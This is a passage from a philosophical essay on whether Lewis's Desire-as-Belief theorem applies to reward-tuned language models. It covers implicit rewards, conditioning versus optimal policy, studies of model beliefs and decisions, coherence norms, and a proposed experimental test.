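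Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as the same and proves that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Broome can still be right that the thesis is consistent with decision theory, because the conflict arises only when one adds the further conditions. The thesis holds in the table, which has four different values and real uncertainty about the response, and it continues to hold after any conditionalization because V(A) is P(G given A). If the case is non-trivial by Nissan-Rozen's standard, a perfectly tuned model must therefore violate at least one of the three conditions. That may be a serious problem for a theory of rational people, but it matters much less for a description of what training does to a set of probabilities, which doesn't have to meet conditions on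 rationality.

### Value before and after the response

Lewis's proof assumes Invariance, which says that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. To test this assumption, we have to choose a quantity to count as desirability. One candidate is the implicit reward, β log(q(y)/p(y)), which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* At the optimum, it equals β log(P(G given y)/P(G)), which is the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks the responses to one prompt correctly.

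Before the model answers, the implicit reward for "Yes" is β log 2, or about 0.69β, because P(G given "Yes") is 0.8 and P(G) is 0.4. Once the model has written "Yes", that response is certain under both models, so the ratio of its probabilities is 1 and the implicit reward is zero. P(G given "Yes") stays at 0.8, because conditioning on the response a second time has no effect. Invariance therefore holds if value is P(G given y), but not if value is the implicit reward.

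The implicit reward behaves like desirability in Jeffrey's theory, where news that one already has is worth nothing. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that this applies even to a possibility that is true in only one possible world. A complete response is the nearest equivalent here. But the match isn't exact. If a tautology has desirability zero in Jeffrey's theory, the desirabilities of the four responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, must also average zero, whereas the implicit rewards in the table average −1.39β. The difference P(G given y) − P(G) does average zero, and it also falls to zero once the response is certain (from 0.4 for "Yes").

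The fall happens gradually over a longer response. At each step, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by what Cohen and colleagues call its soft value, and then rescales. The soft value is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. It is proportional to the probability of G given the text up to and including the token. In the response "Yes, but tell her in person", the opening "Yes" raises the probability of G from 0.4 to 0.81, which accounts for 0.71β of the implicit reward. The remaining words raise it to 1 and account for the other 0.21β, so no implicit reward remains when the response is complete.

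Desire-as-Belief would be hard to defend if we measured desirability by the implicit reward. Every response has an implicit reward of zero once written, so however we converted rewards into credences, a model that had just written "Yes" and a model that had just written "No" would need the same credence that their response was good. Measuring desirability by P(G given y) avoids this, but then Invariance holds, so we can no longer block the proof by denying it.

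An in-context update in a fine-tuned model can reflect a change in reference probability or a change in value. Suppose the user adds that the sister is in hospital, and the probability of "Yes" under a perfectly tuned model falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The new probability is again p("Yes") × P(G given "Yes") / P(G), now for the longer prompt. Perhaps the reference probability has fallen from 0.45 to 0.30, because people who write about relatives in hospital tend to recommend waiting, while P(G given "Yes") is still 0.8 and P(G) is still 0.4. Or perhaps the reference probability is still 0.45, but P(G given "Yes") has fallen to 0.4 and P(G) to 0.3, because raters dislike the advice when someone is ill. Both calculations give 0.6 and measure rewards against the same maximum before and after the message, but the value of "Yes" changes only in the second.

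You can't distinguish these explanations from the answer probabilities alone, but you can if you have access to the reference model, because the ratio of tuned to reference probability stays at 2 in the first case and falls to 1.33 in the second. Neither explanation involves the probability of the user's message, which this stage of training doesn't change.

### When something else supplies part of the text

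The equivalence between tuning and conditioning assumes that the model writes the whole response. The context can also include text from other sources, such as the user's replies in a long conversation, or the output of search engines, programs and other tools that a model calls when it works as an agent. The model's choices affect this text, but the model can't change the text's probability given those choices.

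Suppose that a model must choose between an action with a sure reward of 1 and a gamble in which a fair coin decides between rewards of 0 and 2. Let β be 1, and let the reference model choose each action half the time. Conditioning on G weights each action by the average of exp(r/β):

- the sure action has weight exp(1), or about 2.72
- the gamble has weight (exp(0) + exp(2))/2, or about 4.19

The conditioned model therefore gambles with probability 4.19 / (2.72 + 4.19), or 61%. The optimal policy gambles only 50% of the time. Both actions have an expected reward of 1, so moving away from the reference model would incur a penalty without increasing the expected reward.

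The two answers differ because conditioning on G also changes the coin's odds. Given the gamble and G, the probability of winning is exp(2)/(1 + exp(2)), or 88%. A distribution over complete texts can include this change, but a model playing against a real coin can't change the coin's odds. The gap between the two answers grows as the penalty shrinks. With β at 0.25, conditioning gives the gamble a probability of 96%, while the optimal policy still gives it 50%.

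Cohen and colleagues draw a related distinction between conditioning on a token and setting it by intervention. Suppose two openings are equally probable, and a certain word follows the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1. Conditioning on the word raises the first opening's probability to 75%, while inserting the word ourselves leaves it at 50%. Similarly, the optimal policy chooses its actions but doesn't treat a good result as evidence about the coin. Zhang notes that some of the paper's identities hold for a whole trajectory only if each tool output follows from the text so far. Text that the model writes alone always meets this condition.

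The gamble is a problem for treating P(G given y) as the agent's desirability. With r_max equal to 2, P(G given the gamble) is 0.57 and P(G given the sure action) is 0.37, but the optimal policy treats the two actions alike. Assigning the gamble a value of 0.37 as well would violate Jeffrey's averaging rule, which requires 0.57 because winning has a value of 1 and losing a value of 0.14.

Expected reward obeys the averaging rule and fits the policy's indifference. To keep the conditional thesis, one could divide rewards by 2 and treat the result as the probability of a second event, H. The thesis would then be true of H, but conditioning the reference model on H would not produce the tuned model. Given a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a sure reward of 2, the model conditioned on H would pick the larger 67% of the time, while the optimal policy picks it 73% of the time. Conditioning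 on goodness therefore differs from maximizing value for an agent in an uncertain environment.

### Models that fall short of the optimum

Real tuned models need not reach q\*, because the derivation allows q to be any distribution, whereas a network can produce only those that some setting of its weights allows. Cohen and colleagues study a severe restriction in which the weights stay the same and one fixed list of numbers is added to the model's token scores at every step. This can reach the optimum exactly only if the ideal correction favours the same tokens by the same amounts in every context. In the table, tuning multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by 80. A fixed correction would have to multiply them by 80 even when the sister is in hospital, so new information would change the odds between the two one-word answers exactly as it does in the reference model.

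The target also depends on the training method. Zhang's method penalizes the model for moving away from the recent version that wrote the training data, rather than from a permanent reference model. If each round of training reached its optimum with the same rewards, each would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. In the sister example, "Yes" would have a probability of 0.9 after one round, but "Yes, but tell her in person" would be more probable from the thirteenth round on. The 0.9 would therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

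Another version of Zhang's method scores each token by how much it improves the average reward that follows. Its target differs from q\* even when the model generates all the text itself. If we replace the coin in the gamble with the model's random choice of next word, the probability of gambling is 61% under the optimum for whole responses and 50% under the token version.

Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards in trained models depend heavily on wording. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One used the implicit reward, and the other computed a score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. The implicit kind was usually worse at ranking responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, though it did as well or better on new subjects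 such as mathematics and code. Their analysis shows that training can raise the implicit reward of one response while leaving the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lowering it. This is a problem for any reading of implicit reward as desirability, because Lewis's V applies to propositions, and "Yes" and "You should tell her" recommend the same thing.

They also examined a third kind of reward model, which asks the language model whether a response is good and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This comes close to building Desire-as-Belief into the training, since the reward is an elicited credence that the response is good. This kind generalized much like the one with a separate score, and so differently from implicit reward. Because the comparison used separately trained models, it doesn't show that the elicited credence and the implicit reward would diverge inside one model,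 but it gives some reason to expect that they would, particularly when the wording is new.

A further experiment shows that a model can value a response highly and still be unlikely to write it. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route when asked. These results are compatible because an implicit reward measures how much training has multiplied a response's probability. A correct route can become ten times as probable and still be too improbable to appear.

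### Beliefs and choices in tuned models

The mathematics of the optimum describes responses and rewards but doesn't determine what the network represents about the world. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined what their flight-recommending models represent. They compared two versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tuned on examples from the same task, one using the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian adviser and the other using the flights that users actually preferred. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then shown which one the user preferred. The first version matched the ideal adviser's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untuned model's rate was close to the one in three expected by chance.

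The tuned models put more probability on their favourite flight than the ideal adviser's standard policy did. The researchers therefore compared them with a sharper policy, which multiplies differences in expected utility by four before turning them into probabilities. If two flights differ by 0.55 in expected utility, the sharper policy gives the better one a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.63 under the standard policy. An answer probability of 0.9 may therefore reflect a strong preference, or a weak one combined with a sharper policy.

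Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple probes to decode the models' beliefs about the user, then fed these beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the Bayesian adviser, this raised agreement with the adviser only from 84% to 86%. For the other model, it raised agreement from 69% to 78%. The other model therefore appears to contain information about the user that it does not fully use in its recommendations.

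Probes can find information that a model never acts on, so the researchers also changed the beliefs directly. They partly replaced the internal states with ones typical of a particular preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the model trained on the Bayesian adviser scored 0.77 and the other model scored 0.52, about chance. Giving the second model the first one's beliefs raised its score only to 0.61, so the two models must also differ in how they get from beliefs to choices.

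These beliefs were spread across positions and layers. Changing a single position in a single layer had no effect, and the successful changes covered more than thirty tokens and eight layers. In the upper layers, probes could still detect the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. The belief that affects a choice may therefore differ from the one that is easiest to detect. The experiment also concerned flights and training on examples, and nobody seems to have run a similar test for a belief about what is good in a model tuned by reward.

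*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares stated beliefs with decisions without looking inside the network. Its researchers gave medical cases to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all since superseded. In separate contexts, they asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief a model acts on, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has the condition once we know that probability. The decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Using it alongside the stated probability reduced the error in predicting whether the patient had the condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others.

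The stated probabilities were still related to the decisions. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions moved steadily towards those suited to ill patients as the stated probability rose, and in only one did they clearly move the other way. The test also allows for imperfect rationality, covering agents that choose partly at random and agents that weigh expected utility against a penalty for departing from a default policy, as in reward training. According to the paper, no agent of either kind could fail the test if the stated probability were its real belief.

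That conclusion assumes that the default policy is the same for every patient. But a reference model's policy varies with the text it is given, and at the optimum the reward term is multiplied by the reference model's probability for each response. Suppose the reference model learned from medical writing to defer whenever a record mentions an unusual detail. The tuned model's decisions would then carry information about that detail, so it could fail the test because of its reference model even if its stated probability were sincere. Similarly, the 0.9 on "Yes" could reflect facts about the sister that don't affect the model's stated credence that telling her would be good.

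## Whether Bayesian or incoherent updating makes the premises inapplicable

The claim that a model's desires match its beliefs about what is good can mean that rationality requires the match, or only that the match holds in a particular model, such as the one that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9. Lewis's theorem threatens the first claim however language models update. Whether it threatens the second depends on how that particular model updates, and on several other things that tests against Bayes' rule don't settle.

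*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* treats Desire-as-Belief only as a demand of rationality, for a reason it credits to the philosopher Ruth Weintraub. People often fail to want what they believe to be good, so no theorem is needed to refute the thesis as a description of them. A model that said telling the sister would be good and then advised against it would refute the description just as directly. The descriptive claim is still worth considering for tuned models, because training on ratings might conceivably have made their desires match their beliefs about what is good.

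### If the updating is incoherent

Russell and Hawthorne state Desire-as-Belief for every reasonable combination of credences and desirabilities. A model that updates incoherently may never be in such a state for long, in which case its behaviour has as little bearing on the thesis as a pupil's mistakes have on the rules of addition. So if rationality requires the match between desire and belief, incoherent updating does not avoid the theorem.

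An incoherent model might even match its desires to its moral beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Graham Oddie's suggestion that an ideal agent would keep her desires in harmony with her moral beliefs. If Lewis is right, nobody can have this harmony and be fully rational. A model that achieved harmony only by updating badly would be strange support for the claim that reason demands harmony.

Byrne and Hájek offer the defender a better reply, which is that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealized agents. Limited agents sometimes benefit from following rules that an ideal agent could ignore. A person who is easily tempted might be wise to keep her desires in line with her opinions about what is good, and perhaps the same is true of a model that flattery can sway. But this makes the match between desire and opinion a useful habit, which need not hold exactly or in every state. The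 refutation also applies to some agents who fall short of the ideal, since in the four-case example an agent within 0.04 of conditionalization still cannot satisfy both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance. The reply helps only agents who are far from conditionalizing on the crucial propositions, and it doesn't explain why rationality should require them to have a match that it rules out for agents who update better.

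If a model updates incoherently, the proof against Desire-as-Belief loses a premise, so it no longer derives a contradiction from the thesis as a description of that model. But this doesn't support the thesis, which requires two sets of numbers to agree in every context, because incoherent updating does nothing to make them agree.

The errors would have to leave A and good-A independent, because otherwise the match cannot survive learning A, given Invariance and conditionalization on A. Suppose that the remark "A or good-A" leaves a sloppy updater with credences of 0.30, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05 in the four cases, in the order of the earlier table. Its credence in good-A is 0.60, but only 0.46 given A. The two are therefore not independent, and this agent has much the same problem as one that conditionalized on the remark.

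The order effects that researchers have measured are not of the required kind either. Kawada and Kellis found that each new message reduces the weight of a model's earlier log odds. If the weight is 0.5, the old odds are replaced by their square roots before the new evidence is applied. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely cases, which differ in whether A is true and whether good-A is true. Learning "A or good-A" multiplies the odds of each case it allows against the one it rules out by 100. Learning A does the same for each case in which A is true against each in which it is false. The model's credence in good-A is 0.66 after it learns the disjunction and 0.50 after it then learns A. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.52. The updates do not commute, but when the model learns A after the disjunction, its credence in good-A still falls by 0.16, almost as much as a perfect Bayesian's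 would.

Russell and Hawthorne's exception looks quite different. They allow someone who wants to keep principles like Good News to accept commutativity for "vanilla" propositions, such as that Bea was born in 1985, but reject it for claims about what is good, probable or possible. Such an agent would show no order effects with sums or passages of plain fact. Order effects in those cases are therefore not evidence that a model treats evaluative claims as the exception requires, and a model without them might still treat evaluative claims that way.

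### If the updating is Bayesian

Suppose instead that a model conditionalizes almost perfectly, perhaps after reasoning at length. This does not help the claim that rationality demands Desire-as-Belief, because the theorem never depended on such an agent existing. Hájek and Pettit describe anyone who adheres to Desire-as-Belief as epistemically paralysed, unable to change her mind by the Bayesian rules. A model that does change its mind by those rules therefore cannot meet the demand.

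Refuting the description of one model takes more than good updating. The numbers must be the model's own credences, good-A must be the same proposition before and after each message, and learning A must leave A's desirability unchanged (Invariance). Some context must also have the same effect as learning "A or good-A", or something else that makes A and good-A correlated. Whether Invariance holds depends on which quantity one treats as desirability. It seems possible to write a suitable context.

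Rejecting some of these premises is more useful than rejecting others to someone who wants to keep reading the 0.9 as a credence about goodness. If the model has no credences, that reading fails. If Invariance fails because the desirability scale resets after every piece of news, the shipwreck and the rescue must again seem equally good. If the meaning of "good" changes, the reading would stay closer to its original form, so the premise that its meaning stays fixed needs a fuller treatment.

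### Whether "good" keeps its meaning

Lewis's proof requires good-A to be the same proposition in every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit propose a weaker thesis, on which some proposition serves as good-A for each combination of credences and desirabilities, but the proposition can differ between combinations. They call this thesis indexical, after words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where.

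Several theories of ethics make "good" or "right" indexical. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who says that something is good expresses the belief that she approves of it. James Dreier holds that she is saying it meets certain standards, which may be her own. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness given the agent's own credences, so the proposition expressed by "this is right" depends on those credences. Hájek and Pettit add that "rational", in the Bayesian sense, is plainly indexical in the same way.

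Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If good-A can be any proposition, the agent's credence in some proposition will nearly always equal A's desirability. For example, an agent for whom A has desirability 0.9 also has a credence of 0.9 that a fair ten-sided die will not show a 1, but nobody would conclude that her desire is a belief about the die. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy, and that it is not always easy, because an agent with few distinct credences may have none that matches.

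The four-case example illustrates both points. After the agent learns "A or good-A", three cases remain with a credence of 1/3 each, so every proposition built from them has a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The desirability of A is still 1/2, so none of these propositions has a credence equal to it. If we add an unrelated fair coin to the example, the proposition "A is true and good, or else A is false, good-A is true and the coin landed heads" has a credence of 1/3 + 1/6, which is 1/2. This proposition satisfies the indexical thesis, but it is not a believable account of what "good" has come to mean, so the loophole is useful only with a theory of how the meaning changes.

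Moore's subjectivism is such a theory, but it seems to imply the wrong credences. Someone who mildly wants a cup of tea, and knows it, has credence 1 that she approves of having one, though her desire may be only 0.6. Likewise, an agent who knows her own expectations, and can do the arithmetic, is certain which act maximizes them. Her credence can be between 0 and 1 only if she is unsure of her own state of mind.

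Russell and Hawthorne show that state-relative principles can fail for agents who are unsure of their own state, as when a viewer learns her own valuation of a painting and thereby learns that it is a forgery. A language model could easily be in this position, since its context does not normally record the probabilities its network is about to produce. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 only when a user seems to want encouragement. If the user then reports this figure to the model, the model can infer that it was responding to that wish, which is a reason to think less well of the advice.

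A second objection comes from Lewis's dispute with Bas van Fraassen, who suggested that the content of a conditional varies with the speaker's credences. Lewis asked how people could then disagree about a conditional, or change their minds about one. The same problem arises for "good". If I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we have not contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they can still argue. That reply is fair for two people, but a person asking a chatbot about their sister has less reason to assume a similar mind, although the chatbot's training on human ratings provides some.

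Bradley and Stefánsson, whose version of the thesis allows many degrees of goodness, answer the charge that the shift in meaning is ad hoc. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* argues that Jeffrey's theory forces the shift, because learning A makes A exactly as desirable as a tautology, while conditionalizing on A leaves every credence given A unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 that the sister will hear and take it well, 0.1 that she will hear and take it badly, and 0.5 that she will not hear. These cases are good to degrees 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, respectively. The desirability of her hearing is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and that of a tautology is 0.5. The agent now learns that the sister will hear. To keep the tautology at 0.5, both remaining cases drop by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.1, and the desirability of her hearing becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The credence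 that she will take it well, given that she hears, is 0.8 both before and after the agent learns this. But "things are good to degree 0.8", which was true in the case where she hears and takes it well, is no longer true in any case.

The ranking of the cases has not changed, which is why Bradley and Stefánsson think that even someone who believes in objective goodness can accept the shift. This version is consistent, and because it has more than two levels, it also avoids their drowning-friends example, which refutes Hájek and Pettit's indexical thesis. But as an account of what a chatbot means by "good", it still faces the shipwreck problem, because we would expect a competent model to keep calling a disaster bad after accepting that it happened.

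The meaning of "good" can vary between a model's contexts. A user can stipulate that "good" means profitable, or ask the model to answer as a strict utilitarian would. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be the same in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which a single conversation creates and which ends with it. He also takes from Shanahan and colleagues the related view that a chatbot plays different characters in response to different prompts. If that is right, "good" might express one standard in one conversation and another in the next.

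Variation between conversations does not block the proof, because the proof can be applied to a single conversation, from one message to the next. To block it, the standard would have to change when the user adds "either she will hear or it would be good if she did", and by just enough to restore the match. A model that adopts the user's standards does not behave like this either, because for such a model "good" means good by the user's standards, and that meaning stays fixed as long as the same user is typing. Whatever the model learns about the user's values changes its credences about what meets the standard.

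One can try to distinguish a change of meaning from a change of belief by asking about an imaginary case with all the relevant facts specified. News about the actual sister should not affect whether telling the imaginary sister would be good. If the answer changes anyway, the standard for "good" may have changed.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

A demand of rationality applies only to things that can be rational or irrational. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates a norm of rationality, with a toaster, to which no such norm applies. If language models are like toasters in this respect, neither Desire-as-Belief, understood as a demand of rationality, nor its refutation applies to them.

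Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on its training. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states function properly when they help it predict, whether or not the text is true, and much of the text contradicts itself. They conclude that such a model has no obligation to be coherent. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can give the states a new function, and they may then count as beliefs that ought to cohere.

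Their argument for coherent credences comes from the philosopher James Joyce. The score of a set of credences is the sum of the squared distances of each from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.11 in a proposition and 0.42 in its negation, like the averages from Qwen's answer tokens, score 0.97 if the proposition is true and 0.35 if it is false. Raising both by 0.235, to 0.345 and 0.655, makes them add up to 1 and lowers the scores to 0.86 and 0.24. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, so an agent that aims at truth has no reason to keep the incoherent one.

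This argument less clearly covers beliefs about what is good. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, feedback may connect a model to what the raters believe rather than to the truth, and raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. Desirability is also not part of the score, so the score gives a model a reason to make its credences fit one another but not to make them fit its desires. Showing that Desire-as-Belief constrains tuned models therefore requires a further argument.

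Hofweber and colleagues doubt Bayesian norms of updating, but the theorem still applies. They hold that coherence norms apply to a model's state at a given time however it got there, even if a researcher edited the network. Conditionalizing a coherent set of credences always produces another coherent set, so these norms cannot forbid the state reached by conditionalizing on "A or good-A". If that state is permissible, it refutes Desire-as-Belief as a requirement, even if no rule obliges the model to reach it.

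Goldstein doubts that language models could be coherent enough to have beliefs and desires. Suppose a model's answers reflect uncertainty about how to rank three options. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the order A, B, C, and 0.2 each to the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Asked about two options at a time, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives the more probable answer, its preferences form a cycle, and someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until its money ran out.

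Circular preferences of this kind would undermine the premises more thoroughly than bad updating does. No assignment of desirabilities fits them, so there would be no V(A) to compare with a credence. But Goldstein's argument requires the model to be uncertain about its preferences. He also accepts that a model with a few local circles may still have beliefs and desires, and that a model can avoid such circles within one conversation, where its earlier answers are in its context.

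*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found that models widely violate the standard axioms for rational preference, including transitivity, but violate them substantially less when they reason for longer. It also cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5's choices were highly but imperfectly consistent. Given these results, it is reasonable to look for approximate desirabilities in a model that reasons, after first checking its preferences for cycles.

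Goldstein also cites Lewis's 1988 paper in arguing that token probabilities cannot be expected values. The probability of a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of their expected values. In the earlier table of four responses, the tuned model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.975, while the value of such a response is 0.81. This difference is a good reason not to equate the probability of a response with its desirability, but it does not refute Desire-as-Belief, which equates the desirability of A with the credence in a different proposition, good-A. The credence that "A or B" would be good need not equal the sum of the credence that A would be good and the credence that B would be good.

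Goldstein also claims that no desire comes between a model's internal states and its output, which is harder to accept for tuned models. He sets aside fine-tuning by human feedback as irrelevant to his argument. But at the optimum of reward training, a response's probability depends on its reward as well as its probability as text, so something at least resembling desire has shaped the output.

### A direct test

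Researchers could check the descriptive claim about a particular model by measuring its choices and its answers about goodness before and after adding a critical message. They could do this without first settling whether the model is rational.

For the choices, they need a scale with fixed ends. They could pick one outcome that the model treats as certainly bad and one it treats as certainly good, then find the gamble between them that it finds as attractive as A. If that gamble has a 10% chance of the good outcome, the desirability of A is 0.1. For the answers, they could ask the model whether it would be good if A were true and compare the probabilities of assent and dissent. They could also record the probability of "Yes" to "Should I tell her?", because that number seemed to be both a desire and a belief.

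The test is much more sensitive when A is improbable. In the earlier example with credences of 0.01 in A and 0.1 in good-A, learning "A or good-A" raises the credence in good-A to 0.92. A model that under-updates as badly as the Llama with a slope of 0.457 would still go from 0.1 to about 0.48, a far larger shift than rewording usually causes.

The message has to convey the disjunction and as little else as possible. The prompt could describe a program that prints the disjunction if and only if it is true, and then report that the program has printed it. That report is equally likely in all three cases where the disjunction is true, so a reader who trusts the description should conditionalize on the disjunction alone.

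To detect a shift in meaning, researchers could put the standard of goodness into words, for instance that the sister would be glad, a month later, to have heard. They would choose a scenario in which the model at first treats this as equivalent to its being good that she hears, and use the spelled-out standard in the program's sentence. If all three measurements start at 0.10, the clearest possible results after the message are these:

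| Desirability, from choices | Credence that it would be good | Credence that she would be glad | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Desire-as-Belief fails for this model |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | "Good" may have shifted with the context |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | The match has survived this message |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The message had no effect on the credences |

A model should give the first result if it conditionalizes, keeps the meaning of "good" fixed and values the specific possibilities as before. The second result could also mean that the model failed to carry the update from one question to the other. The imaginary case with all its facts filled in would help distinguish these explanations. In the fourth result, the match holds only because the model did not update on the evidence when it should have.

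The third result would be the surprising one, because the model's desire for the sister to hear would be nine times as strong as before, although the message gave no information about how things would go if she did. Researchers should then add the second critical message, that A is true, and check whether the desirability falls along with the credence, which conditionalizing would return to 0.10. Choices can reveal this only if the model can still give A up, so the scenario would need something like a box that the model already owns and may exchange for a gamble.

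Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation. A model that has just written that her hearing would be good has a reason to choose accordingly, so the agreement might come from its previous answer. Researchers interested in what Goldstein calls the agent of the context could repeat the test with all the questions in one conversation. If the match appeared only there, it would reflect how the model keeps to what it has said, and the 0.9 it gives in a fresh conversation would still not be a credence about what is good.
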